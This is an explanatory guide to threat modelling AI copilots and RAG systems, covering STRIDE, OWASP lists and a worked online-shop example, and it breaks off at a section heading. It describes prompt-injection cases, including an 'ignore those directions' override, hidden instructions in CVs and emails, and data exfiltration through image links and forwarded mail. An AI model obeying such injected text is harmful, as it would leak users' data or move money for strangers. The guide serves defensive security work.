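# Threat modelling AI copilots: listing threats and matching controls for each architecture

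## What a copilot is and what threat modelling asks about it

An AI copilot is an assistant built on a language model (a program that continues text) and placed inside a product or workplace tool, usually with a connection to documents or other systems. Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong in each part of a system's design and deciding what to do about each problem. Security engineers developed the practice for ordinary software, and most of it applies to copilots unchanged, but the text that goes into the model creates difficulties.

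### One request through a copilot

An online shop might give its customer-service staff a copilot. An employee asks it whether order 5512 has shipped and whether the customer can still return it. The question goes first to the orchestrating software, ordinary code that runs the whole exchange. That code searches the shop's documents for relevant text, perhaps the returns policy and the customer's latest emails. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and the searchable documents the corpus. The code then assembles a prompt, one long piece of text containing the developer's standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the employee's question.

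The model takes in the prompt and produces text. Here the first output will probably be a request to use a tool, a function that the surrounding software can run, such as an order lookup. The model cannot run anything itself, so the software does the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the output is an answer, which the software checks, formats and displays.

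Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and the rest of that suite, works in much the same way. Microsoft says Copilot first "grounds" the user's prompt by adding emails, chats and documents retrieved through Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its customers' data. Copilot then sends the enlarged prompt to the model. Before showing the answer, it post-processes the response by making more calls to Graph, running security, compliance and privacy checks, and generating commands for the app. Copilot can access only data that the signed-in user already has permission to see. It also stores each exchange in a chat history, which needs protection too.

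The model is only one component of a copilot. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* states that "The model is not the system" (OWASP is a non-profit community that publishes security guidance). A finding about a model's security may not hold for the retrieval layer or the tools around it. A company that rents its model from a supplier is still responsible for securing its prompts, retrieved data, user identities, tool permissions and output handling.

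### The four questions

Threat modelling works on representations of a system, in the definition of the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, and the purpose is to bring out concerns about security and privacy. A representation can be a whiteboard sketch, so the work can begin before anyone writes code. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises it as four questions:

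1. "What are we working on?" The answer describes the system, or the part of it that is changing.
2. "What can go wrong?" This produces the list of threats.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" Each threat on the list gets a decision.
4. "Did we do a good job?" Here the team looks back over its own analysis.

People often change the first question to "What are we building?", but Shostack objects that this leads a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that would be expensive to change. A team that is adding a refund tool to the shop's copilot should start with the refund tool. The third question allows a team to reduce a risk, remove it by redesign, pass it to someone else or accept it. The Manifesto softens the fourth to "a good enough job". Shostack thinks this helps beginners but draws attention away from longer-term results, such as whether later tests and incident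 reports turn up fewer problems.

An asset is anything worth protecting, such as customer records or the money the refund tool can pay out. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds less tangible assets, such as users' trust in the answers and the integrity of the instructions in the prompt. A threat is a specific way an attacker or an error could harm an asset, and a control is a measure that makes the threat less likely or less harmful.

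Teams usually answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the data moving between them. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* uses circles for code, boxes for people and servers outside the system, and drums for storage. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. An attacker is likely to get a first foothold at one of these boundaries.

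The shop's diagram has one boundary between the employee's browser and the orchestrating software, and another between that software and the order database. A third lies around the customers' emails, because strangers wrote them. This boundary is easy to miss because the emails are kept in the shop's own storage and look internal.

### STRIDE

"What can go wrong?" is hard to answer from a blank page, so many teams use a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, named after the initials of six types of threat. It comes from *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a paper addressed to Microsoft's product teams. The paper appeared in an internal Microsoft journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not publicly available for more than a decade. The original list included "Spoofing of user identity", "Tampering with data" and "Repudiability". Microsoft's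 *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* uses the shorter names common today.

| Type | Meaning | Example in the shop's copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passing as someone else | An outsider logs in with a stolen staff password and questions the copilot as that employee |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Someone edits the returns policy in the corpus, and the copilot starts quoting a one-year return window |
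| Repudiation | Acting in a way one can later deny | An employee has the copilot pay a refund, and the log shows only the copilot's own account |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to the wrong people | An answer about one customer's order includes another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | A script sends enormous questions until the month's model budget runs out |
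| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one does not have | A trainee without refund rights gets the copilot to pay one |

Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries were added to STRIDE after the 1999 paper. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, combined the checklist with the diagram. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (2008) describes a company method that centres on the diagram and applies the six threat types to each element in it.

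The types overlap. Microsoft's own engineers have warned that STRIDE is not a rigorous classification, since an attacker who gains extra privileges can usually tamper with data as well. The trainee's refund could go under either type. This matters little in practice, because STRIDE is meant to help people notice threats, and they can do that even if they list a threat under the wrong type.

A more serious limitation for copilots is that they can fail without an attacker, for example by confidently giving a customer the wrong return deadline. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system's resources, which is broad enough to include accidents. But none of the six types clearly covers a wrong answer that somebody believed. Microsoft wants teams to treat overreliance on incorrect outputs as seriously as security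 failures, so a team that uses only the checklist has to add this threat itself.

### Instructions and data in the same text

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a vulnerable application runs it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the input to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret it as a command.

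David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that language models have no equivalent. A model processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the returns policy and a stranger's email all arrive in the same sequence. Developers can mark parts of the sequence as data and train the model to prioritise instructions from trusted sources. Both measures make attacks harder, but neither gives the guarantee that a parameterised query does, and David C thinks it quite possible that nothing ever will.

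This causes problems for the diagram as well as the software. A trust boundary is useful because the code that receives data across it can treat that data as untrusted. When an email crosses from storage into the prompt, it lands next to the developer's instructions, and no boundary drawn inside the prompt will keep them apart. For this reason, Microsoft calls the code that assembles the prompt "a first-class security boundary". Two other properties make the analysis harder. The same input can produce different outputs, so an attack that fails in one test may succeed in the next. Tools and stored memory can also carry one bad output into other systems. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* therefore has teams map prompt construction, memory access, tool calls and points of human approval. An older diagram might well have left all of these inside a single circle.

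Prompt injection attacks exploit this mixing. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) introduced the name and reported an experiment by Riley Goodside. Goodside prompted GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate some text from English to French. The text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and output "Haha pwned!!" instead, which the model followed. This is direct prompt injection, in which attackers type the hostile text into the system themselves.

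Indirect prompt injection needs no such access. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant instructions in content the system is likely to retrieve, so that another user's request brings them in. The targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose browser sidebar could read the page a user had open. Instructions on that page steered the assistant even when the user could not see them. An attacker can also send the text by email or put it in code that a programming assistant will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate.

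Direct injection requires a staff login, while anyone who can email the shop can attempt indirect injection. Some developers dismiss prompt injection because they confuse it with jailbreaking, which is tricking a model into saying something its vendor prohibits. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who think prompt injection means getting a chatbot to recite a recipe for napalm will conclude that it only embarrasses the vendor and isn't their problem to fix.

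### Borrowed authority

How much harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the copilot has permission to do. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates an older version of this problem with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

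A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, without being able to specify which one it was using for a given file. The shop's copilot has the same defect if it calls the payment system through its own account. When the trainee asks for a refund, the payment system accepts the copilot's credentials and pays the refund. Kohnfelder and Garg listed the server version of this mistake in 1999, under both information disclosure and elevation of privilege.

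The usual remedy is to have the copilot act with the permissions of the person using it, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does. This stops the trainee if the permissions are right, which in document stores they often are not, but it doesn't stop the stranger's email. When the model follows an instruction in a message, the copilot uses the employee's authority on behalf of the sender, who has none. Hardy could fix the compiler by making it present a specific authority for each file. But David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it cannot reliably tell whose request it is acting on, and advises designers to limit the damage instead of hoping for a complete fix.

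Data theft requires a combination that Willison named the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. An email assistant can have all three by itself. An attacker could email it a request to forward the owner's password-reset messages to an outside address and delete the originals. Information can also leave by less obvious routes than a "send" function. When the copilot loads an image or the user clicks a link, the web address can contain the stolen text.

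This problem still occurs in major products. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three ways to use emails to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. An unread email was enough, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft has patched all three, and the security firm that found them knows of no affected customers. Limiting a copilot to its user's permissions does little to prevent this kind of theft, because the attacker wants the victim's own files.

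The trifecta also complicates Shostack's advice to analyse only the part under work. Suppose the shop's copilot can already read customer records and incoming email, and a team adds a tool that fetches web pages. The tool adds little risk by itself, but it gives this copilot the third element, a way to send data out, so any email already in storage could now be used to steal data. A team can keep its scope narrow and still check whether each change completes the trifecta.

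### Why a list of AI risks is not a threat model

The best-known published list of AI risks is OWASP's top ten for language-model applications, which ranks prompt injection first. OWASP describes the list as an awareness tool and says it is deliberately incomplete. Threat modelling then selects which threats apply to a given system. Amazon Web Services' *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* also uses such lists as input to the second question. It adds that the language model is only one part of the workload, so familiar threats such as stolen credentials still belong in the analysis.

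AWS has its teams describe threats by filling in a fixed sentence with the source, its prerequisites, the action, its effect and the assets harmed. For the shop, one such sentence would be: "A customer who can email the shop can hide instructions in a message that the copilot later retrieves, which leads to an unapproved refund and costs the shop money." Only the general idea of hidden instructions comes from the list. The email route, the retrieval step and the refund tool come from the shop's architecture, and a control could be placed at each of them.

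A second copilot answers questions from the manufacturer's published manuals and has no tools, no private data and no way to send anything out. Prompt injection still applies to it, but the worst result is probably a bad answer. That may be serious if the manual is for a chainsaw, but no one can use the copilot to empty an account or steal a mailbox. Prompt injection would be on the list of threats for both products, yet they need quite different controls.

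All of this depends on an accurate picture of the system. Microsoft tells teams to model the system as it actually operates, rather than the simplified version in the design documents. If a developer connected the refund tool for a demonstration and never disconnected it, the refund threat exists whether or not the tool is on the diagram.

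## From an architecture diagram to a list of threats

Suppose the online shop now puts a copilot on its website for customers. A signed-in customer types a question into a chat page. The orchestrating software, or orchestrator, searches the shop's help articles and past support tickets and sends the relevant passages to a model on a supplier's servers. The model may answer, or it may output a request to look up an order or pay a refund. If it outputs a request, the orchestrator calls the shop's order API, which lets software read and change orders.

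A team can turn this design into a list of threats by going through the diagram one element at a time, looking up known attacks in a catalogue, or answering a fixed series of questions about the design. These methods overlap a great deal, but each misses some threats, and the team will not assign controls to threats that are missing from its list.

### The support copilot's diagram

| Kind of element | In the support copilot |
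|---|---|
| Outside parties | Customer; support staff; hosted model |
| Processes | Chat page; orchestrator; help desk; order API |
| Data stores | Document store (help articles and past tickets); order database; chat log |
| Data flows (replies travel back along the same flow) | Customer to chat page; chat page to orchestrator; orchestrator to hosted model; orchestrator to document store; orchestrator to order API; order API to order database; orchestrator to chat log; customer to help desk; staff to help desk; help desk to document store; chat log to help desk |

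The help desk is the software in which employees answer tickets and write help articles. A first sketch would probably leave it out, because the copilot never calls it. Hernan and colleagues have some rules of thumb that catch this kind of omission. Every data store needs a writer and a reader, and a process always stands between the person and the store. Without the help desk, the diagram would show no source for the tickets in the document store and no reader for the chat log. The log's readers matter because when an employee opens an old conversation, text that the model wrote for a customer appears in a browser inside the company.

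The diagram has four trust boundaries. One separates customers from the shop, and chat messages and tickets cross it. Another separates the shop from the model's supplier. A third is in front of the order API, because the API can pay out money, and a fourth is around the past tickets, because customers wrote much of the text in them.

Data can be dangerous in both directions across these boundaries. In *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, GTKlondike drew a similar diagram for a generic application and argued that developers should distrust the model's output as well as the user's input, since a user can influence what the model writes. The shop's orchestrator should therefore treat a refund request from the model as if the customer had typed it.

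### STRIDE per element

When Microsoft's teams first used STRIDE, they held a big meeting and asked what the spoofing threat, the tampering threat and so on were for each part of the diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* calls this ad hoc. The teams later noticed that some threat types make no sense for some elements. A data store only holds data and runs with no privileges, so elevation of privilege doesn't apply to it. An attacker can impersonate a person (spoofing), and a person can deny having done something (repudiation), but the other four types don't really fit people. The teams put the types that apply to each kind of element in a table, and the method became known as STRIDE per element.

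| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | | Yes | For logs | Yes | Yes | |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |

The version that Hernan and colleagues published in 2006 did not list repudiation as a threat to data stores. Microsoft added it the following year because attackers may flood a log with entries to hide what they did.

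For the support copilot, the table produces 73 combinations, counting repudiation for the chat log only. Each one becomes a question, such as whether someone could impersonate the model supplier's server or whether a dishonest employee could change a help article. Many can be answered quickly. Hernan and colleagues advise spending the most effort on the most exposed flows, and they accept finding the same threat twice. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) reports that Microsoft used to have people brainstorm threats from a diagram and found that this worked much better with some structure, though the post gives no figures.

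Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, applied the method to a health assistant built on a language model. Their diagram had five outside parties, seven processes, four data stores, 33 data flows and eight trust boundaries. They listed prompt injection as tampering in two places, on the flow from the user to the web application and at the model itself. Listing it twice was useful because it suggested two controls. A security team can filter incoming text, and data scientists can fine-tune the model to reject hostile prompts. These teams often work separately, so each might otherwise assume the other has dealt with the problem.

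How a team draws the model affects which threats it finds. Nagaraja and Bahsi ran the model on their own infrastructure and drew it as a process, so all six threat types applied. They write that if they had called a supplier's model through an API, they would have drawn it as an outside party, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. The shop calls its model this way. A team that follows the table literally will ask whether someone could impersonate the supplier, but not whether hostile text could change the model's behaviour, when it checks the model. It may still catch prompt injection on a flow or at the orchestrator, but it would be safer to check the hosted model against all six types.

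Some threats also need several elements at once. Hernan and colleagues conceded that nobody could prove that components which are safe separately stay safe when combined. The lethal trifecta is an example. In the support copilot, a ticket can supply the hostile text, the order database holds the private data, and the chat page may provide the way out. None of them looks especially alarming in its own row of the table. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a later paper on the same health assistant, reduces this problem by treating every flow across a boundary as a potential attack route.

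### Looking threats up in a catalogue

STRIDE applies to any software, so it doesn't cover how people attack language models in particular. Catalogues of attacks on AI systems do, and the most detailed is ATLAS, which the American research organisation MITRE maintains. It groups attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage) and technique (how they try to achieve it). Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends that teams assess ATLAS for threat modelling, because teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook security risks or treat them as boxes to tick.

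ATLAS grows so quickly that a threat list copied from it in the summer of 2025 would have been out of date by the end of the year. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 version. By November there were 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and an update in February 2026 added more techniques aimed at agents. MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique, which helps a team decide which ones to address first. "Feasible", for example, means that researchers have shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting.

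No catalogue covers every threat. Nagaraja and Bahsi compared ATLAS with the OWASP top ten of the time and found direct equivalents for seven of OWASP's ten entries, but none for insecure output handling, excessive agency (giving a model more power than it needs) or overreliance. They added the first two to their own list of attacks but left out overreliance because they assumed the model's outputs were trustworthy. That is a large assumption for a health assistant, and it shows how a scoping decision can remove a threat from an analysis.

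Catalogues also take time to use. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) rates ATLAS as high effort to learn and to use. Shostack considers the OWASP top ten easy to learn but says some of its entries overlap. Shostack proposes PHANTOM-B as an alternative and rates it as low effort on both counts. The name is a mnemonic for eight problems: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), non-explainable answers, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Teams apply these only to the parts of the diagram that involve a language model and use STRIDE for the whole system. Several of the eight can happen without an attacker, so PHANTOM-B covers confidently wrong answers, which have no clear place in STRIDE.

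### The AI Exchange's decision tree

The AI Exchange, an OWASP guide of more than 300 pages, starts from the design instead of the attack. The team answers a series of questions, and each answer adds threats to the list or leaves them off. OWASP groups the questions by kind of harm. The first seven concern manipulated model behaviour, and the rest concern leaks, theft and a few other threats.

1. Is the model generative? A copilot's model always is. Direct prompt injection then applies if an attacker can type input and the output could do harm. Indirect prompt injection applies if the software puts untrusted data into the prompt.
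2. Who trains or fine-tunes the model? The shop's supplier does, so the shop has to consider whether someone corrupted the model before the shop began using it. A company that trains its own model also has to protect the training data and the model from tampering.
3. Does the system add data to the prompt? OWASP counts retrieved passages, stored memory and the developer's standing instructions. An attacker might change this data, or steal it from wherever the company keeps it.
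4. Who runs the model? Whoever does must stop attackers from altering it while it is in use. For the shop this is the supplier's job, and the shop's part is to choose a supplier it can trust.
5. Does the model classify things, as a spam filter does? If so, someone may try evasion, which means fooling the model with misleading data and no instructions at all.
6. Can the model trigger actions? This usually makes the earlier threats more harmful. It doesn't add a new one.
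7. Can one of those actions send data to an attacker, and can the manipulated model reach sensitive data? If both are true, the system has the lethal trifecta.
8. Does the company train the model on sensitive data? The model might then reveal it. Attackers may also reconstruct training data from the model's responses (model inversion) or find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set (membership inference). The shop trains nothing, so it can skip these.
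9. Does the system add data to the prompt? The team has answered this already, but the concern now is leakage. Any passage that goes into the prompt can come out in an answer.
10. Did the company train a model that is worth stealing? The shop did not.
11. Is the input sensitive? Retrieved passages count as input too. A hosted model has to receive the prompt in readable form, so OWASP suggests checking what the supplier logs, how long it keeps the logs and whether the licence allows customers to opt out.
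12. Does the model produce text? The text could contain a script that runs when a web page displays it.

OWASP has every team, whatever its answers to the tree's questions, consider resource exhaustion, in which somebody overuses the system until it becomes slow or expensive. Teams also need to analyse ordinary software threats separately, because the tree covers only threats specific to AI. It also leaves out bias and hallucination, such as a copilot inventing a return deadline, because OWASP limits it to manipulation by attackers.

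### Four versions of the same copilot

The tree is most useful for comparing designs. Suppose the shop builds its copilot in stages, starting with plain chat, where the model receives only the developer's standing instructions and the conversation. The shop then adds retrieval over articles and tickets, a connection that can read orders, and finally the ability to pay refunds.

| Version | Threats that enter | Earlier threats that get worse |
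|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Direct prompt injection; changed or leaked standing instructions; a corrupted model from the supplier; leaks of what customers type; scripts or harmful links in answers; runaway costs | |
| Added retrieval | Indirect prompt injection through tickets; planted or altered documents; theft of the document store; other customers' details in answers; data theft through links in answers | Input leaks, because ticket text now goes to the supplier |
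| Added read-only backend | Lookups of other customers' orders; hostile text inside order records; harmful values in requests to the API | Data theft, because orders contain addresses and purchases; runaway costs, because one question can cause many lookups |
| Added refunds | Unapproved refunds; refunds that the shop cannot trace to a person; false claims that persuade the model to pay | Both kinds of prompt injection, which can now cost the shop money directly |

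With plain chat, a customer who injects instructions mostly affects their own conversation. OWASP asks companies to decide whether they mind if users who seek offensive output get it. The shop might mind more about a screenshot of its copilot promising everyone a 90% discount. A stranger's text can enter the conversation only if the customer pastes it in.

Retrieval adds the most AI-specific threats, because it changes the answers to questions 1 and 9 and makes the answers to 3 and 11 more serious. Anyone who can send the shop a ticket can now put text into another customer's prompt. Past tickets may also contain names, addresses and complaints that the copilot could repeat to the wrong person.

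A lookup through the order connection counts as an action under question 6, even though the connection is read-only. If the orchestrator uses its own account for every lookup, a customer might get the copilot to read someone else's order. The results also go back into the prompt, which GTKlondike listed as a separate weakness because backend output can carry hostile text or private data to the model. At the shop, a customer might put hostile text in the delivery note when placing an order.

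Adding refunds changes the answers least. The answer to question 6 was already yes, so a team that records only yes or no would produce almost the same list of threats for a copilot that reads orders and one that pays out money. OWASP also advises teams to consider what the action is, with examples ranging from adding a database entry to closing a watertight door in a ship. The team has to take this step seriously to distinguish the two designs.

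Question 5 may also need a new answer at this stage. If the model decides whether a customer qualifies for a refund, it is classifying claims as valid or invalid. A customer can then lie about a broken kettle, and a prompt injection filter won't catch the lie because the claim contains no hidden instructions. Shostack imagines a case between lying and prompt injection, in which a claim submitted to an expenses system includes a story about a grandmother who always approved her employees' out-of-policy expenses. The untraceable refund comes from STRIDE's repudiation category, which none of the tree's questions cover.

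### Removing threats that cannot do harm

A list of every possible threat is too long to be useful, so teams prune it. OWASP describes companies that needlessly defend against model inversion even though their training data isn't sensitive.

Its other example is an agentic system, meaning one whose model can trigger actions without a person approving each of them. If the system reads untrusted data, indirect prompt injection is possible in theory. But if the company's only concern is a leak of sensitive data, and the system has no way to send data to an attacker, the threat "remains theoretical" and the company does not have to treat the risk.

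This reasoning is valid and can save a lot of work. A team can also apply it mechanically. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) describes a filter that takes facts about a deployment, such as its network exposure and the type of its data sources, and keeps only the risks that apply. In an e-commerce illustration, it reduced 38 attacks to 12. But if one of the facts is wrong, the filter can remove a real threat without anyone noticing.

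OWASP's example depends partly on leaks being the only concern, and the shop could easily be wrong about that. An injected instruction that makes the copilot quote a false returns policy or pay a refund does harm without sending any data out. The shop could rule out prompt injection as a route to data theft and still need to address it because of these other harms, so it makes sense to remove combinations of threat and harm from the list, but never a whole threat.

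The second is that the system has no way to send data out. Teams tend to look for a tool with a name like "send email" and stop when they don't find one. The support copilot has no such tool, but there are several other ways out:

- The answer itself goes to whoever asked the question. If the attacker is a customer, the copilot can simply display the stolen data.
- The chat page may load images automatically or show clickable links, and their web addresses can carry private data.
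- The help desk displays old conversations to staff. Even if the chat page blocks outside images, the help desk may load them.
- A refund request might include a free-text reason. If the shop copies that reason into a confirmation email, the model can write to someone's inbox.

The order of the tree's questions makes this mistake more likely. Question 7, about sending data out, applies only if the model can trigger actions. A team with the retrieval version of the copilot would answer no to question 6 and might skip question 7. OWASP mentions image links in a note beneath that question. Elsewhere in the guide, it warns that a retrieval system can have the trifecta without being able to trigger actions, because read access to sensitive documents and a link in the output are enough. A reader who follows only the questions could miss both warnings.

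Tools that look harmless separately can also leak data when the model uses them together. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of an agent that fetches sensitive data through one interface and then puts it in a response a user can see, even though each tool enforces its own restrictions.

A better check is to start at the model and follow its text along every flow in the diagram. At each stop, the team should find out whether the text will cause software to load something and whether anyone outside the company can read the text. The team should also write down why it removed each threat. If the chat page later starts displaying images, the team can then see from a note such as "removed because the page shows plain text only" which threat has come back.

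### The OWASP Top 10 of August 2026

Many teams begin with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, which comes from a different OWASP project than the AI Exchange. OWASP published the current edition in August 2026. It is the first edition with a ranking based on recorded incidents as well as practitioners' opinions.

The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. Classifiers then sorted the 6,639 incidents that had enough detail. A vote by hundreds of practitioners counted for three quarters of each entry's ranking, and the incidents counted for one quarter. The project's leaders chose these weights because one unusual year of data might otherwise override the practitioners' judgement. The incidents can still change an entry's position when they differ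 greatly from the vote.

The table lists the entries in the order reported by SC Media and takes their 2025 ranks from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The last column applies the entries to the shop.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | First version of the support copilot it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Plain chat |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Plain chat, and far more with retrieval |
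| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Read-only backend |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Plain chat |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Plain chat, through the supplier |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Plain chat |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Plain chat |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Plain chat |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Retrieval |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Plain chat |

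Hidden context exposure replaces "system prompt leakage" and covers anything in the prompt that users are not supposed to see, such as tool descriptions. Vector and embedding weaknesses concern the numerical index that many retrieval systems search. Improper output handling fell the furthest, but its scope grew to include programs that automatically fetch images or other resources named in the model's output, which is one way data can leave the support copilot.

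Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but the incident count alone would have dropped it from the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This may well be right, but the incident data can't confirm it. The count would also be low if attacks were rare, if victims didn't notice them, or if people recorded them under their results, such as a data leak. The reason to treat prompt injection first in the shop's copilot is the architecture, which lets strangers supply text to a model that can pay refunds.

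By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, though it was near the top of the incident record. It ended up seventh because the vote carried three quarters of the weight. Invicti thinks this is probably still too low, because software increasingly acts on a model's answers without a person reading them first. The result also makes the omission of wrong answers from STRIDE and the decision tree look more serious, since the threat that security methods are least equipped to find is one of the most common in the records.

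A more basic limitation of a top-ten list is that most of its entries apply to every version of the copilot. Eight of the ten already apply to plain chat, and all ten apply once the copilot can read orders. A team that only ticks the entries that apply would therefore get the same result for the version that reads orders and the version that pays refunds.

The list also omits whole categories of threat. Its leading authors distinguished in 2026 between a model that is a component of an application and a model that acts for itself, with tools and memory. A separate OWASP list from December 2025 covers the second kind. The shop's copilot becomes the second kind somewhere between retrieving information and issuing refunds, so its team needs both lists. Neither list replaces an analysis of the ordinary software. A flaw that lets any signed-in customer read any order by changing a number in a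 web address would expose the whole order database without involving the model. None of the ten entries specifically covers whether the shop can prove who asked for a refund when a customer disputes it.

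## Threats and controls when the copilot retrieves documents

With retrieval added, the shop's copilot answers customers from help articles and past tickets. It can't look up orders or pay refunds yet. Most of the new threats come from a document reaching the wrong person's prompt or from text in a document changing the answer.

A document passes through five stages on its way to a customer. Ingestion brings it into the system, and indexing makes it searchable. Retrieval selects it in response to a question, and augmentation puts it into the prompt. In generation, the model writes an answer and the chat page displays it.

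In *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Ward and Harguess (2025) examined a generic assistant that answers employees' questions from internal documents. They concentrated on disclosure of sensitive information and on poisoning, which means planting or altering data to change the system's answers. They proposed six groups of controls: input validation, adversarial training and testing, monitoring, data governance, lifecycle management and incident response. Their treatment of poisoning applies well to the shop. But none of the six groups is a check on which documents each user may retrieve, and a copilot that serves thousands of customers from one index depends on that check.

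### Ingestion

Employees write the shop's help articles, and anyone who contacts the shop writes part of a ticket. Either can contain an injected instruction or a poisoned fact. For example, a ticket might tell the copilot to send everyone who asks about returns to a fake phone number, while an article might falsely state that the return window is 365 days. A filter that looks for instructions would miss the false return window because it reads like any other policy.

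Ward and Harguess treat outsiders and insiders separately. An outsider has to get a document into the system and work out how the system uses it. An employee can skip those steps and change documents directly. Employees can also cause the same harm unintentionally, by pasting in a supplier's unchecked text.

The main control is a staging area that new documents must pass through before the copilot can retrieve them. Software scans the files for malware, and reviewers or automated checks remove personal information and compare factual claims with trusted references. Each approved version gets a cryptographic signature and a record of where it came from. The signature shows that nobody has changed the document since its approval, though the document may still be wrong.

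A second employee can realistically approve a few hundred help articles, but nobody will fact-check every ticket. The shop could label tickets as customer-written and treat them as untrusted at every later stage. Alternatively, it could leave tickets out of the corpus and have employees turn useful solutions into articles. This takes more work but removes the easiest way for strangers to get text into the corpus.

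### Indexing

The indexing job splits each document into chunks, usually a few paragraphs long. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that chunks about similar subjects get similar vectors. The index stores each vector with the chunk's text and metadata, such as the document's ID and owner. The index is therefore a second copy of the corpus, and problems arise when it differs from the original.

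Permissions are easy to lose when documents are copied into an index. The help desk shows customers only their own tickets, but that rule is in its code, not in the tickets. The indexing job reads every ticket through its own account. Unless it writes the owner's ID on each chunk, the index has no record of who may read that chunk. The labels also go out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when a policy changes, the metadata on every affected chunk must change too.

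One label per ticket may not be enough either. Customers are allowed to read their own messages, but not the internal note in which an employee suspects them of fraud. The job has to label the note separately or leave it out.

Deletion has the same weakness. If an employee erases a ticket at a customer's request, the copilot can still quote it until the indexing job removes its chunks from the index. The copilot may also quote withdrawn articles, because last year's returns policy may match a question just as well as this year's. The job should process deletions as soon as they happen and compare the document IDs in the index with those in the help desk every night to catch any it missed. Old text may also survive in backups and the chat log, so those need their own deletion rules.

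Someone with write access to the index can bypass the help desk. They could change a chunk's text or its owner label, and an employee who reviewed the original article would see nothing wrong. They could also change only the vector, so that the real returns policy never comes up in a search. The shop should give write access only to the indexing job and regularly compare the stored text with the source. This comparison won't reveal an altered vector, so the team also needs to recompute some vectors or rebuild the index from time to time.

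The last threat at this stage is embedding inversion, or recovering text from its vector. A vector has to preserve much of the text's meaning for the search to work, and an attacker can train a model to turn it back into words. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in retrieval systems, traces most of the privacy problems of vector databases to such leakage. It found relatively few proposals for protecting the embeddings themselves, apart from exploratory work on adding noise or using synthetic data. Some researchers encrypt vectors while preserving the distances between them, but *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that protections of this kind often reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality.

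A thief who copies the shop's whole index doesn't need inversion, because the index also contains the chunks' text. Inversion matters more if the shop stores the vectors separately from the text, perhaps with an outside search provider, and assumes they are anonymous. The safest policy is to protect the vectors and their backups as carefully as the tickets. The shop can also remove addresses and phone numbers before embedding, since these rarely help answer questions.

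### Retrieval and permissions

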